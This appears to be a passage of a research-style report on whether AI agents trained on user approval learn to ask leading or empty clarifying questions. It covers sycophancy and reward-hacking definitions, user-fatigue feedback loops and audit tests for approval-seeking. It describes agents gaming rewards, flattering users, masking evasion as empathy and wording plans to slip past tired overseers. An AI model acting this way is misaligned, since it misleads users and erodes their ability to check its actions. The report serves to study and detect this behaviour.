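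The third version offers a choice, like "Do you mean inactive accounts or duplicates?", while the first two each give people one answer to accept. A majority agreed with whichever statement the interviewer read out. Similarly, an agent that asks users to approve its best guess will often get a yes even when the guess is wrong. Rewarding agreement would then reinforce both the guess and the wording of the question.

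The wording of a leading question can add to acquiescence, the respondent's own tendency to agree. The crime statements were one-sided but gave no hint of what the interviewer hoped to hear. "You mean the inactive accounts, right?" does give a hint, so it may draw more agreement than a plain statement would.

The 17% comes from a survey and doesn't estimate how often users will wrongly agree with an agent. A user who wants to keep the inactive accounts has good reason to object, while survey respondents lose nothing by answering a question about crime carelessly. But survey respondents have set aside time to answer, and an agent interrupts people who are busy with something else. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with an agent's clarifying questions and users with real work at stake.

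### A loop between tired users and training

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that training could make careless approval worse. They write that supervising an agent is tiring, and that people who rely on automation gradually lose the attention and skill they need to supervise it. A tired user approves a plan as long as the explanation reads fluently, even one that an alert user would study and might not approve.

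If the developer counts a tired user's approval as a success just like an alert user's, the model learns as much from one as from the other. Training then favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These give users less reason to read closely, so their next approvals are even less careful. Mitchell and colleagues stress that no developer has to intend this. Measuring approval is enough to cause it when the goal is a correct action that someone has properly checked.

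Their paper takes a position and supports it with earlier research. It doesn't measure the loop. Whether the loop would start depends on how many approvals come from tired users, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose alert users approve 80% of plans that spell out the risks, but only 60% of smooth summaries, because they want the details. Tired users approve 85% of the detailed plans and 95% of the summaries. If *t* is the share of tired users, the summary earns more approvals when:

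0.60 + 0.35*t* > 0.80 + 0.05*t*

This holds once more than two thirds of users are tired. As the summaries then spread, more users stop reading and *t* rises further. When fewer users are tired, the same reward favours the detailed plan, and users' attention keeps the agent honest.

Some evidence supports the separate steps. The fall in refusals from 17% to 5% suggests that attention declines within a session, and at least one company, Cursor, trains an agent on users' responses. In the earlier experiments with human evaluators, training on approval produced work that people accepted more often but that was not much more correct. The evidence does not yet include a deployed agent whose plans or questions became easier to skim because tired users had approved them.

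Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorize actions in the middle of a long plan, which takes more effort to follow. They also accept that training on preferences can help, provided the developer audits approvals against an independent measure of how well people check. A later section covers their proposals for monitoring this.

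If such a loop exists, it is more likely to show up in plans and questions than in permission prompts. Users already approve 97% of permission prompts, so training could raise that rate by at most three percentage points. They reject 39% of plans, so wording that makes plans easier to accept could raise the approval rate much more.

Automated approval may further increase the share of users' answers that respond to plans and questions the model wrote itself. In Amazon's internal trial, Kiro's new reviewer handled roughly 97% of the actions it examined without asking anyone. Users who see fewer routine prompts may read the remaining ones more carefully, which would weaken the loop, but a reward based on their answers would also act more directly on the model's wording.

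## Whether this is sycophancy, reward hacking or something else

If training made an agent's questions easier to approve, researchers could call the result sycophancy or reward hacking. The distinction matters because developers test for the two differently. Researchers wrote the published definitions with a model's answers in mind, so applying them to its questions, as this section does, is inference.

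### Who gives the cue

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* counts a model's response as sycophantic only if it meets three conditions. The user must have given a cue by expressing a belief, preference or assumption. The response must shift towards that cue. The shift must also damage what the paper calls epistemic integrity, for example by hiding a doubt or leaving out a relevant alternative.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about a draft, "This introduction is already clear enough for a top conference, right?" This leading question is the cue. An assistant that says yes and advises against revising the draft meets all three conditions.

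In the customer records example, the roles are reversed. The user said "old" without defining it, and the agent supplied "inactive accounts". If the user agrees too readily, the user has shifted towards the agent's cue. The question "You mean the inactive accounts, right?" therefore does not meet the first condition, however much damage it does.

The empty question comes closer to sycophancy. "I'll clean up the old records as you asked" accepts the user's unspoken assumption that the request is clear, and it leaves out the alternative reading. The definition covers implicit cues and responses that accept an assumption without examining it. But an agent that guesses without asking accepts the same assumption, so on this reading the label doesn't distinguish the empty question from a guess. Annotators might also disagree about whether the label applies. When three of them applied the conditions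 to 48 items, they agreed least about whether the user had given a cue (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

A leading question can also create the cue for sycophancy later in the task. Once the user has said "yes, the inactive accounts", the agent has a stated preference to follow. If it then finds thousands of duplicates and hardly any inactive accounts, and carries on without mentioning this, it meets all three conditions. *SWAY* (2026), which proposes a measure of sycophancy, cites controlled experiments in which models were substantially more sycophantic when the user's message was not a question. A leading question can get an unsure user to send that kind of message.

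### Broader definitions

Besides the definition about matching beliefs, Sharma and colleagues use a broader one, in which a sycophantic model "seeks human approval in unwanted ways". This covers approval-seeking questions because it applies no matter who gives the cue. An older description by Cotra, quoted in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, also covers them. It describes people who satisfy the letter of an instruction or please someone in the short term, whatever happens later. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems, counts responses that shift towards "cues of evaluator approval" as sycophancy, which would include an agent asking "Shall I go ahead?" because it had learned that raters like the question.

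These definitions leave open which ways of gaining approval are unwanted. A user may approve of the neutral question too, and for good reason.

Tests of sycophancy are narrower than these definitions. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identified five ways of measuring it. Four of them give the model a cue to go along with, such as a user's persona, the challenge "Are you sure?", a misleading keyword or a misleading image, and check whether its answer changes. The fifth has another language model judge the output. None of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive the behaviour, although the word "sycophancy" implies trying to win people's approval. Tests that supply the cue don't check whether a model introduces cues of its own, so a model could do well on them and still ask leading questions.

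A recent taxonomy of sycophancy, in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), does include leading questions. The paper defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement and lists seven forms. One of them, implicit agreement, includes "leading questions that signal agreement while preserving deniability" and guiding users to the conclusion they already prefer. For example, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the sycophantic reply calls the science "complex and still debated", then asks which aspect interests the user most. Like "Shall I go ahead?", that question is easy to answer and leaves the mistake uncorrected.

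The agent with the customer records steers the user towards its own guess, which counts as sycophancy only if the guess reflects what the user seems to want. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built also scores how a model responds to a user's claims, and "clean up the old customer records" makes no claim about which records are old. When a user does make a claim, the grader places the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Clarifying questions have their own category near the challenge end, and implicit validation is near the other end. The same leading question could therefore get a low or a high score for agreement, depending on which category the grader chose.

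Even if leading questions are a form of sycophancy, reducing other forms may not reduce leading questions. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared how models internally represent agreement with a false claim (such as "18 − 12 = 5"), agreement with a true claim, and praise for the user. They used only problems the model solved correctly when nobody suggested an answer. For each behaviour, they took the model's average internal activity when the behaviour was present and subtracted the average when it was absent, which gave a direction in the model's internal space.

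In the early layers, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, but by layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07. The direction for praise was distinct throughout. Adding one of these directions to the model's activity, or subtracting it, changed the corresponding behaviour and left the others mostly unchanged. Vennemeyer and colleagues didn't study questions, but if praise and agreement are separable, leading questions may be too, so a developer who has trained a model not to flatter users would still need to check its questions.

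### When an empty question is reward hacking

Whether a behavior is reward hacking depends on how a score relates to the goal behind it, so it doesn't matter who gives the cue. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) say in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that it occurs when optimization shifts a model towards outputs that maximize the measured reward while degrading the true objective. The *EvalSafetyGap* definition quoted near the beginning is looser and requires only that the intended outcome doesn't improve.

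The earlier calculations show when a question meets the stricter condition. The net expected score stands for the true objective:

| Reward | Change in behaviour | Measured reward | Net expected score | Reward hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database check, questions free | Silent guess to empty question | 60% to 60% | −2 to −3 | No, merely useless |
| User's sign-off | Silent guess to empty question | 80% to 90% | −2 to −3 | Yes |
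| User's sign-off | Silent guess to leading question | 80% to 93.7% | −2 to 1.44 | No, an improvement |
| Clicks on "accept" | Neutral to leading question | 0 to 0.58 | 9 to 1.44 | Yes |
| Clicks on "accept" | Neutral to empty question | 0 to 0.72 | 9 to −3 | Yes |

Whether the same empty question is reward hacking or merely useless depends on the reward. Judging the leading question requires knowing what the agent would otherwise have done, because it is an improvement if it replaces a silent guess but reward hacking if it replaces the neutral question. The empty question also does little harm if the user stays alert. If asking carried no penalty, the net expected score would remain at −2, and a higher sign-off rate would count as reward hacking only under the looser definition.

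Formal definitions classify the sign-off reward as a whole differently. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), Skalse and colleagues call a reward hackable if it ranks one way of behaving strictly above another that is strictly better by the true objective. Sign-off is hackable in this sense because it ranks the empty question above the silent guess. But the paper adds that we can't tell from hackability alone whether the trained agent will do harm.

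Under a more demanding test from Laidlaw and colleagues, quoted in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a reward is hackable only if the behaviour that maximizes it is worse, by the true objective, than some reference behaviour, such as the agent's behaviour before training. If everyone answers the neutral question, it has both the highest sign-off rate (100%) and the best net score, so sign-off is not hackable by this test. The test also applies only to rewards that track the true objective to begin with, which excludes a pure click reward because it ranks the three questions in reverse order of their worth.

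Like *HARVE*, *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) lists sycophancy as a kind of reward hacking. Wang, Tian and colleagues group it with excessive politeness and length as surface features that models exaggerate because they correlate with high scores. Wording a question to draw agreement would fit this group. But reward hacking also includes questions that have nothing to do with agreement. Cursor's coding agent asked questions to put off risky edits, which raised its score without anyone having to say yes. Reward hacking is therefore the better-supported name for the cases observed so far. Calling them sycophancy would require evidence that the training rewarded users' approval of the questions.

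### Explanations that don't involve reward

An agent may ask easy questions because people do. *AGENT-CQ* (Siro, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) compared clarifying questions written by people and by language models for a search system. About 81% of the human questions were yes/no questions, compared with 70% for a GPT model with a basic prompt. People also asked for confirmation more often, in 18% of their questions, compared with 7% for that model and under 2% for the other three set-ups. Human evaluators ranked the human-written questions last for helpfulness, on average. A model that merely imitated people would ask many yes/no questions, but such questions can be informative, and the study used search queries rather than agents' tasks.

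If imitation is the whole explanation, easy questions should be about as common before reinforcement learning as after it. Comparing a finished agent with the raw model isn't enough to check this. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 13 versions of openly available models, taken at different stages of training. Dropping a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent from the raw models but present in every version trained further. Further training usually starts with imitation of example conversations, before any reward for approval, so a habit missing from the raw model may still come from imitation.

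Instructions can also determine how an agent asks. When Siro and colleagues prompted GPT models in two other ways, about 73% of the questions were multiple choice instead of mostly yes/no. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a prompt that has the agent rate how unclear the request is from 0 to 1 and requires it to ask whenever the rating reaches a set threshold. Deng and colleagues instruct their questioner to ask one concise question about the user's intent and nothing that a tool could look up. If instructions are the cause, rewriting them should change the questions without further training. A change would be weaker evidence for this explanation than no change would be against it, because a firm instruction may also suppress a habit that the agent learned from rewards.

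Politeness should affect the tone of a question but not its content. A polite agent could write, "Sorry to interrupt, but do you mean inactive accounts or duplicates?", which is as informative as the blunt version. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* doesn't count politeness or warmth alone as sycophantic. If politeness explained the empty question, the agent would soften all its messages about equally and still name both options. Rewarding agreement could instead lead the agent to omit the options without changing its tone.

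The agent may also fail to recognize what it doesn't know. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes an extreme test that replaced the task description with "xxxx" and let the agent either act or ask a question. The history and available actions remained, so an agent could continue from habit without a readable task. If this is the problem, the agent should sometimes stay silent when it needs an answer and sometimes ask when it doesn't. Its useless questions should also include open ones that take effort to answer. The planning test described earlier, in which models uncovered many irrelevant facts, fits this explanation.

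Finally, the agent may be right to check. A cautious agent asks for confirmation mainly before steps that are hard to undo, tells the user what is at stake, and stops if the answer is no. For example, it might ask, "This will permanently delete 4,000 accounts; continue?" An agent rewarded for agreement would ask wherever a yes was likely, whether or not the step was dangerous, and leave out details that might make the user hesitate.

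Several of these causes can operate together. Imitation or an instruction could produce the first few empty questions, and an approval reward could then make them common. Evidence that a habit began with imitation therefore doesn't rule out the reward as a contributing cause.

### Asking as a remedy for sycophancy

Some researchers see clarifying questions as a cure for sycophancy. Ranaldi and Pucci (2026), in *Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy*, argue that models agree too readily because they never explicitly decide whether to agree. They trained models to begin each reply by choosing one of three actions: ask for clarification, go along with the user, or contradict the user. After a question, the simulated user replies and the model chooses again. The reward for a conversation is roughly:

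R = η · accuracy − α · questions − β · needless contradictions − γ · agreement with a misleading cue

Accuracy counts only when there is a known correct answer. The four Greek letters set how much each part matters. The researchers sampled several conversations per problem, found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward, and trained the model to imitate the best conversation that used that sequence.

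The share of Llama-3-8B's answers that followed a user's misleading hint fell from 44% to 12% on multiple-choice questions and from 89% to 29% on opinion questions. The model had also learned to contradict users, so the drop can't be due only to asking clarification questions.

Ranaldi and Pucci gave a model requests based on false premises, such as a wrongly attributed text, and found that how often it asked a question depended on the penalties for asking and for agreeing. With no penalty for either, the model asked first in 6% of cases and went along with the user in 84%. With a low penalty for each, it asked first in 72%. Raising only the penalty for asking reduced this to 14%. Raising only the penalty for agreeing reduced it to 19%, because the model usually contradicted the user instead.

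The reward counts questions regardless of their content, and the simulated user's reply comes from a template. An empty question would therefore incur the same penalty as a good one and might well get the same reply. In the paper's example, a user believes that a politician deserved the Nobel Peace Prize, and the model asks which achievements the user thinks merit it. This question could expose a weak argument or invite the user to build a case for a belief they already hold, much like the closing question about vaccines.

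Asking also gives the user another chance to push the model towards a mistake. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) had six models judge whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine. The models changed 4–11% of their answers when a follow-up message asked whether they were sure. When they were told they were wrong, their accuracy was on average 6.3 percentage points lower than with a single message. The paper's separate counts of reversed answers imply a larger drop, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The models were also older, had no tools, and hadn't asked for the user's view.

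The remedy and the worry about approval-seeking are compatible because they involve different alternatives to asking. Ranaldi and Pucci's alternative is to endorse a false belief, and even a mediocre question is better than that. In the customer records case, the alternative to an empty question is a neutral one, which is far better. The subject of the question also matters. Users are the authority on which records they want to remove, so the agent should normally follow a clear answer, but it should treat their view on whether a review is genuine only as evidence, because they aren't the authority on that. Clarification can reduce sycophancy if the agent asks for something the user knows and remains willing to disagree about the rest.

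## How to detect questions asked for approval

An agent may ask "Shall I go ahead?" because asking earned approval rewards in training, because people often ask that question, or because it is following an instruction to check. The wording is the same in each case, so an auditor has to look at what the agent does with the answer, how users respond to different wordings, and what happens when the reward changes.

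Five tests can detect questions asked for approval. The first is to plant a known gap in a request, which is a standard research method. The second is to compare training runs that differ in one reward, which researchers have done, but not with an approval reward. The other three are to swap the user's answer, have the agent predict it, and reword the question. These three are proposals that draw on published methods.

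### Swapping the answer

The answer-swap test needs a recorded run in which the agent asked a question. The auditor restores the agent and a copy of its database to the moment before the user replied, supplies a different reply and lets the agent continue. Because an agent's behavior varies by chance, the auditor repeats this several times with each reply, then measures how the final databases differ.

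The neutral question about the customer records passes easily because the answer changes what the agent does. The agent archives if the user answers "inactive accounts" and deletes duplicates if the user answers "duplicates." "Shall I go ahead?" also passes, because the agent cleans up after a yes and stops after a no, but this shows only that the agent obeys a refusal.

A stricter version of the test changes the user instead of the word. The auditor describes two users, one who wants archiving and one who wants duplicates deleted, and replays the run with each user's reply. With the numbers used earlier, 97% of each group says yes to the empty question, so the agent treats both groups alike and the question fails the test. After the leading question, the agent archives for 98% of the users who want archiving and 60% of those who don't, a difference of 38 percentage points. After the neutral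 question, the difference is 100 points.

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check to a coding agent's questions before they reach the user. For each candidate question, a language model writes three programs that assume one plausible answer and three that assume another. The method runs all six on at least seven shared inputs and keeps the question only if the two groups give different outputs on at least one input. It counts an output only when two of the three programs in a group produce it, so that a single faulty program can't make a question look important.

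The check discards some good questions along with the bad. When Fang and colleagues removed it from their method with GPT-5-mini, the share of questions that matched a known gap in the requirements fell from 36% to 28%, but the share of gaps the questions found rose from 35% to 39%. They also point out that finding no difference doesn't prove the two answers are equivalent, because the inputs may have missed the case where the answers diverge.

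Another variant deletes the answer instead of replacing it. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* scores a reply by how much it raises the probability that a fixed model gives to the correct result:

score = log P(correct result | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct result | conversation without it)

If a user wants duplicates deleted and says so, the probability of the right action rises from 0.4 to 1, and the score is +1.32 bits. If the same user carelessly says yes to "You mean the inactive accounts, right?", the probability falls from 0.4 to 0.29, and the score is −0.46 bits. This variant can detect a misleading yes, but only when the auditor knows what the user wanted.

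The answer-swap test can also misclassify questions. A good question will look empty if the agent ignores a useful answer. Asking whether to start with customers A to M or N to Z will change the order of the agent's steps without improving anything, so the auditor should compare final results. An empty question such as "Shall I go ahead?" will look informative if the simulated user adds information it didn't request, as in "Yes, archive the inactive accounts."

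*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) studies how an agent would have acted if the user had written a different request. It represents a run as the user's prompt, the agent's actions, the environment's feedback and the agent's final report, and edits the prompt. The answer-swap test applies the same idea later in the run, so everything the agent did before asking stays fixed.

### Predicting the answer

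In the prediction test, the auditor pauses the agent just before it sends a question. A copy of the agent then estimates how likely each reply is and how much harm a mistake would do. The auditor uses a copy because making a prediction could change what the agent asks. After the user replies, the auditor compares the prediction, the reply and the stakes across many questions. A question is suspicious if the agent could predict the answer almost perfectly and a mistake would have done little harm.

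Parts of this procedure already exist. Deng and colleagues use a model to summarise the user's hidden goal from the conversation so far, before any clarification. Dong and colleagues' value-of-information method uses a model to predict how users with different intents would reply.

A test based only on predictability would wrongly flag some of the best questions as approval-seeking. An agent can be 97% confident of a yes both to "This will permanently delete 4,000 accounts; continue?" and to "Shall I go ahead?" The deletion question still passes the answer-swap test, because a no saves the accounts of a user who didn't want to lose them. The two tests disagree because only the deletion question has high stakes. In the example, the rare no to that question prevents an average loss of 30, while the answer to "Shall I go ahead?" prevents none.

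The leading question shows up differently, as a gap between predicted and actual answers. Suppose the agent expects a yes 60% of the time, assuming users answer truthfully, but gets one 83% of the time. Across a hundred such questions, that gap is far too large to be chance. Either users agree too readily or more of them want archiving than the agent thought, and the prediction test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

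This method's main weakness is that it relies on estimates from the agent being tested. A poorly calibrated agent may be sincerely unsure about something obvious. If developers penalized predictable questions, an agent could also learn to report more doubt, or higher stakes, than its behaviour suggests.

### Rewording the question

To distinguish eager agreement from a real preference, the auditor can randomly assign users to three groups and word the same question differently for each. The first group gets the agent's wording, "You mean the inactive accounts, right?" The second gets the reverse, "You mean the duplicates, right?", and the third gets a neutral version. The auditor then measures how much the wording changes the share of users who appear to want each option.

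If users who want archiving agree with the reversed question as readily as the others agree with the original, 75% of users will say yes to it. The two yes rates then add up to 158%, although nobody wants both outcomes. Changing the wording alone lowers the share who appear to want archiving by 58 points, from 83% to 25%. Survey researchers used this design in the experiment on the causes of crime.

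The versions must differ in only one respect, which is easy to get wrong. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, audited SycEval, a benchmark that measures whether models give in to objections. SycEval was meant to compare objections made before the model answers with objections made afterwards. But at the two weakest levels of objection, only the early ones named an alternative answer. Naming one raised the share of replies that followed the user by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. When both kinds of objection named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five conditions tested.

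Comparing the neutral question about the records with the leading one has the same flaw, because they differ both in the word "right?" and in how many options they name. The leading question and its reverse differ only in the option they name, so comparing them is cleaner. The auditor also needs real people, because how simulated users react to "right?" depends on the model playing them.

Reversing the wording of a question does not detect questions that give the agent no useful information. Users who want a clean-up will say yes to "Shall I go ahead?" and no to "Shall I hold off?" These answers are consistent, but the agent still does not learn which records are old. Tired users may also say yes both to deleting 4,000 accounts and to keeping them, which would make a necessary confirmation look manipulative. A hasty yes to a reversed question can set off the wrong action, so the auditor should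 use a copy of the database.

Applied to the running example, with users who read the confirmation before replying, the three tests give these results:

| | Answer swap: difference between users | Prediction: likeliest reply | Prediction: value of the answer | Rewording: shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 100 points | 60% | 12 | 0 |
| Leading question | 38 points | 83% | 4.44 | 58 points |
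| Empty question | 0 | 97% | 0 | 0 |
| Confirmation before deletion | 100 points | 97% | 30 | 0 |

### Planting a gap in the request

Benchmarks that plant ambiguity start with a complete task and a known correct result. The researcher removes details, records what is missing and gives the agent the shortened request. A simulated user who knows the full version answers the agent's questions. The researcher then measures the share of missing details the agent asks about and the share of its questions that address none of them.

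Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, built a benchmark called AskBench by removing details from existing exam questions. One original question describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain, while the shortened version mentions only "a patient" with chest pain. A judge model reveals a missing detail only when the tested model asks for it. Coverage is the share of answered cases in which the tested model obtained every missing detail before answering. A second measure is the share of cases in which it asked at least one more question after it had everything it needed.

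In the customer records task, the planted gap would be the meaning of "old", which the neutral question targets and the empty question doesn't. But an agent could ask "Shall I go ahead?", then ask which records the user means, and still get full coverage. AskBench's measure of redundant questions wouldn't count the empty question either, because the agent asked it while something was still missing. An auditor looking for approval-seeking would need to score each question separately.

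Some simulated users make these questions easier to detect. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' experiments, the user replies "That is irrelevant" to any question that the background information can't answer, so each such question can be found in the log. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, lists "generic querying" among the common failures, including questions like "Is there anything else you need?", which gets no specific reply from the simulated user. Another failure is guessing silently, for example by assuming that "clean up" means dropping rows with missing values.

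Leading questions are harder to catch this way. *SWE-Clar* (2026) has coding agents build software from incomplete requirements. Its simulated client confirms or corrects any interpretation the agent proposes, and a second model checks each reply for accuracy. This client would always answer "You mean the inactive accounts, right?" truthfully, so the leading question would score as well as the neutral one. The benchmark does score what the agent learned separately from whether the software works, which helps distinguish poor questions from poor programming.

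Agents' questions also often miss the gap a benchmark has planted in the task, so a miss alone doesn't show that an agent was seeking approval. In Fang and colleagues' tests with four models, 45% of the questions matched a known gap with their filtering method, and 42% did when the models decided whether to ask. Some of the other questions may have addressed real ambiguities that the benchmark's designers overlooked, and asking for confirmation before an irreversible step may be justified even if it fills no gap. A better sign of approval-seeking would be that users can answer most of the off-target questions with a quick yes, but not most of the on-target ones.

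### Changing only the reward

None of these tests shows that a reward caused the behaviour. To show this, a developer has to train two copies of the same model on the same tasks, with the same simulated user and settings, and give only one of them an approval reward. People who don't know which copy asked each question then sort the questions into neutral, leading, empty and justified confirmations. The developer compares how the mix changed in each copy from before training to after. If the starting model already asks many empty questions, imitation or instructions are the more likely cause.

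The share of questions that are empty matters more than the total number asked, because that share may rise even as an agent asks fewer questions, as in the earlier example with raters.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* includes a comparison of this kind for a different reward. Two versions of a three-billion-parameter model had the same starting point, random seed and bonus for asking when a query was ambiguous. Only one also received a reward for how much the user's reply helped. Both learned to ask at similar rates, but only the version with the extra reward used its questions to improve its answers. The other version scored close to zero on answers it gave after asking a question.

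This is direct evidence that a single reward can change the quality of questions without changing their number much. The effect was much smaller in a seven-billion-parameter model, where removing the reward lowered the score after a question from 0.77 to 0.70. Each result comes from one random seed. The experiment shows that the method works, but neither version was trained on approval, so it doesn't test whether such training leads to approval-seeking questions.

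Even a well-run comparison would not show which feature of a question raters had liked. If approval training made "Shall I go ahead?" more common, raters might have liked it because it is short rather than because it invites a yes. Further training runs could test this by correcting the ratings for length. Outsiders can rarely run such experiments on a commercial model, because they would need access to its training.

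### What usage logs can show

Logs from deployed agents are easier to get, at least for the companies that run them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, examined a sample of 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code and gave the most common reasons why the agent stopped:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between proposed approaches | 35% |
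| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% |

The 11% would include both "This will permanently delete 4,000 accounts; continue?" and "Shall I go ahead?", so it doesn't measure approval-seeking. The 35% could likewise include choices that make no difference to the result. Claude itself assigned the reasons, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the underlying conversations by hand.

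Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This fits an agent that asks when it is unsure, though Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so a high rate of questions may be intended. In the same study, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Some of those interruptions may have come when the agent should have asked a question.

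Logs would be more informative if an auditor checked how often users who said yes to a question later objected to the result. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, includes cases where the agent stops to ask a question. It also sorts users' later objections into corrections, rejections and reports that something still doesn't work. In the customer records example, 29% of users who say yes to the leading question want something else, as do 40% of those who say yes to the empty one. None of the users who answer the neutral question truthfully do. This check would miss any mistakes that users don't notice.

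### Signs that users have stopped checking

Mitchell and colleagues propose monitoring how well people supervise an agent, and several of their signals could also help to detect approval-seeking:

- **Review time:** whether users spend less time checking while approving just as often, or spend no longer on complicated work than on simple work.
- **Override rate:** whether users disagree with the agent less often as a session goes on or the work gets harder.
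- **Planted errors:** whether users catch a known mistake that the auditor has inserted.
- **Style and fatigue:** whether the agent's messages become more confident or easier to skim as users show signs of tiring.

They also suggest tracking whether users ask for more information when the stakes rise. That signal and the comparison of style with fatigue are their own proposals, and the others come from earlier research on automation and monitoring.

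Review time is a poor guide to whether a question was useful. In the experiment reported in *Is That Clear?*, 180 people each made three everyday decisions with an assistant's help, and two of the three answers they received broke a stated requirement. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. On average, they spent 55 seconds reviewing each answer and accepted 60% of answers unchanged, compared with 81 seconds and 46% for the others. They also accepted more of the faulty answers, 52% compared with 39%.

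The researchers chose questions whose answers could affect the recommendation, and the assistant used those answers. Informative questions therefore led to less checking and more approval, the pattern an auditor might expect from empty questions. Participants chose between two options, so the study doesn't show whether questions that invited an easy yes would have made them even less careful.

Among people who had answered the assistant's questions, 60% accepted an answer with a mistake in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. They were also less likely to point out a mistake in a part it had asked about (23% compared with 37%). These results suggest that an auditor who planted errors only in topics the agent had not raised would overestimate how closely users were checking.

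A falling override rate can also have harmless causes. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Users may object less because the agent gives them less reason to. Experience also changes how people supervise. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and interrupted it in 5% of turns, while experienced users let it run without approvals in over 40% of sessions and interrupted it in about 9% of turns. An auditor who counted only approvals would miss the extra interruptions.

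Planted errors avoid this problem because the auditor knows that the user should have objected. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands was a test of this kind. Such tests measure the user's attention but don't show why the agent asked.

Comparing the agent's style with the user's fatigue comes closest to the agent's behaviour. An auditor could record how many options each question offers and whether a yes is enough to answer it, then check whether these features change as the user's replies get shorter and faster. Such a change could also occur because an agent has less left to find out late in a task and may have good reason to ask for a simple confirmation. The auditor could rule out that explanation by replaying the same moment with only the user's earlier replies edited to seem either alert or tired. This replay extends an idea from Mitchell and colleagues, who report no results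 for the original.

They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, since an employer could use the data to judge staff. Any signal can also lose its value once someone optimizes for it. For instance, if a developer rewarded longer review times, an agent could earn the reward by writing longer questions.

### Why a sycophancy score can look normal

Benchmarks like SycEval script the user's side of the conversation and test only how the model responds. A model can do well on them and still ask leading questions.

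The scores also depend on details that have little to do with sycophancy. When Gupta and colleagues moved an instruction about the reply's format from the user's objection into the original question and slightly reworded it, one model gave in 19.0 points more often on the same 36 items, and another 7.8 points less often. A modest change in a score after training could therefore come from the template, and an unchanged score is weak evidence that the agent's questions haven't changed. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, standard tests also often failed to detect harmful behaviour that models had learned from user ratings.

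### What an agent's stated reasons can show

Asking an agent why it asked a question may not reveal whether it was seeking approval. Scores given during training influence which wording prevails, and the model can't look up those scores when it explains itself. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, as with the booking agent that described its evasion as empathy.

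An agent's stated reason for asking is more useful when treated as a prediction of its behavior. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) judges a model's explanation by whether it helps someone predict the model's answers to related questions. Suppose the agent says it asked "Shall I go ahead?" because deletion can't be undone. If that is the reason, it should also ask before other irreversible steps and proceed without asking when a backup exists. If it asks just as often with a backup, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

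If the prediction holds, the auditor has learned when the agent asks, but not which reward trained it to. Reasoning that openly mentions pleasing the user ("they'll like being consulted") is a good reason to run the other tests. The absence of such reasoning doesn't rule out approval-seeking, because training can reinforce a well-rewarded wording even when the agent has no intention to please.

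## Rewards and penalties that favour informative questions

A developer who finds that an agent asks empty questions has to change what earns a reward to get better ones. Researchers have published several ways to do this, from penalising each question to waiting to see how the task turns out before assigning a reward. They wanted better questions in general, and none of them tested whether their agents became less inclined to seek approval. The scores below for the customer records questions are therefore calculated from the published formulas and the invented numbers used earlier.

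### Charging for every question

The simplest remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward each time the agent asks a question. If the task score reflects what the user wanted, this removes the worst questions first. Any penalty makes the empty question score lower than not asking, while the neutral question still scores higher than not asking until the penalty reaches 12.

If the reward is the user's sign-off, a fixed penalty per question can discourage the wrong question. In the earlier example, users accepted 80% of results when the agent asked nothing, 90% after the empty question, and 88% after the neutral question if 12% of users never answered it. A penalty worth nine percentage points leaves 81% for the empty question and 79% for the neutral one, so the empty question now earns more than asking nothing and the neutral question earns less. The penalty lowers the reward for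 every question equally, so it can't correct a reward that ranks them in the wrong order.

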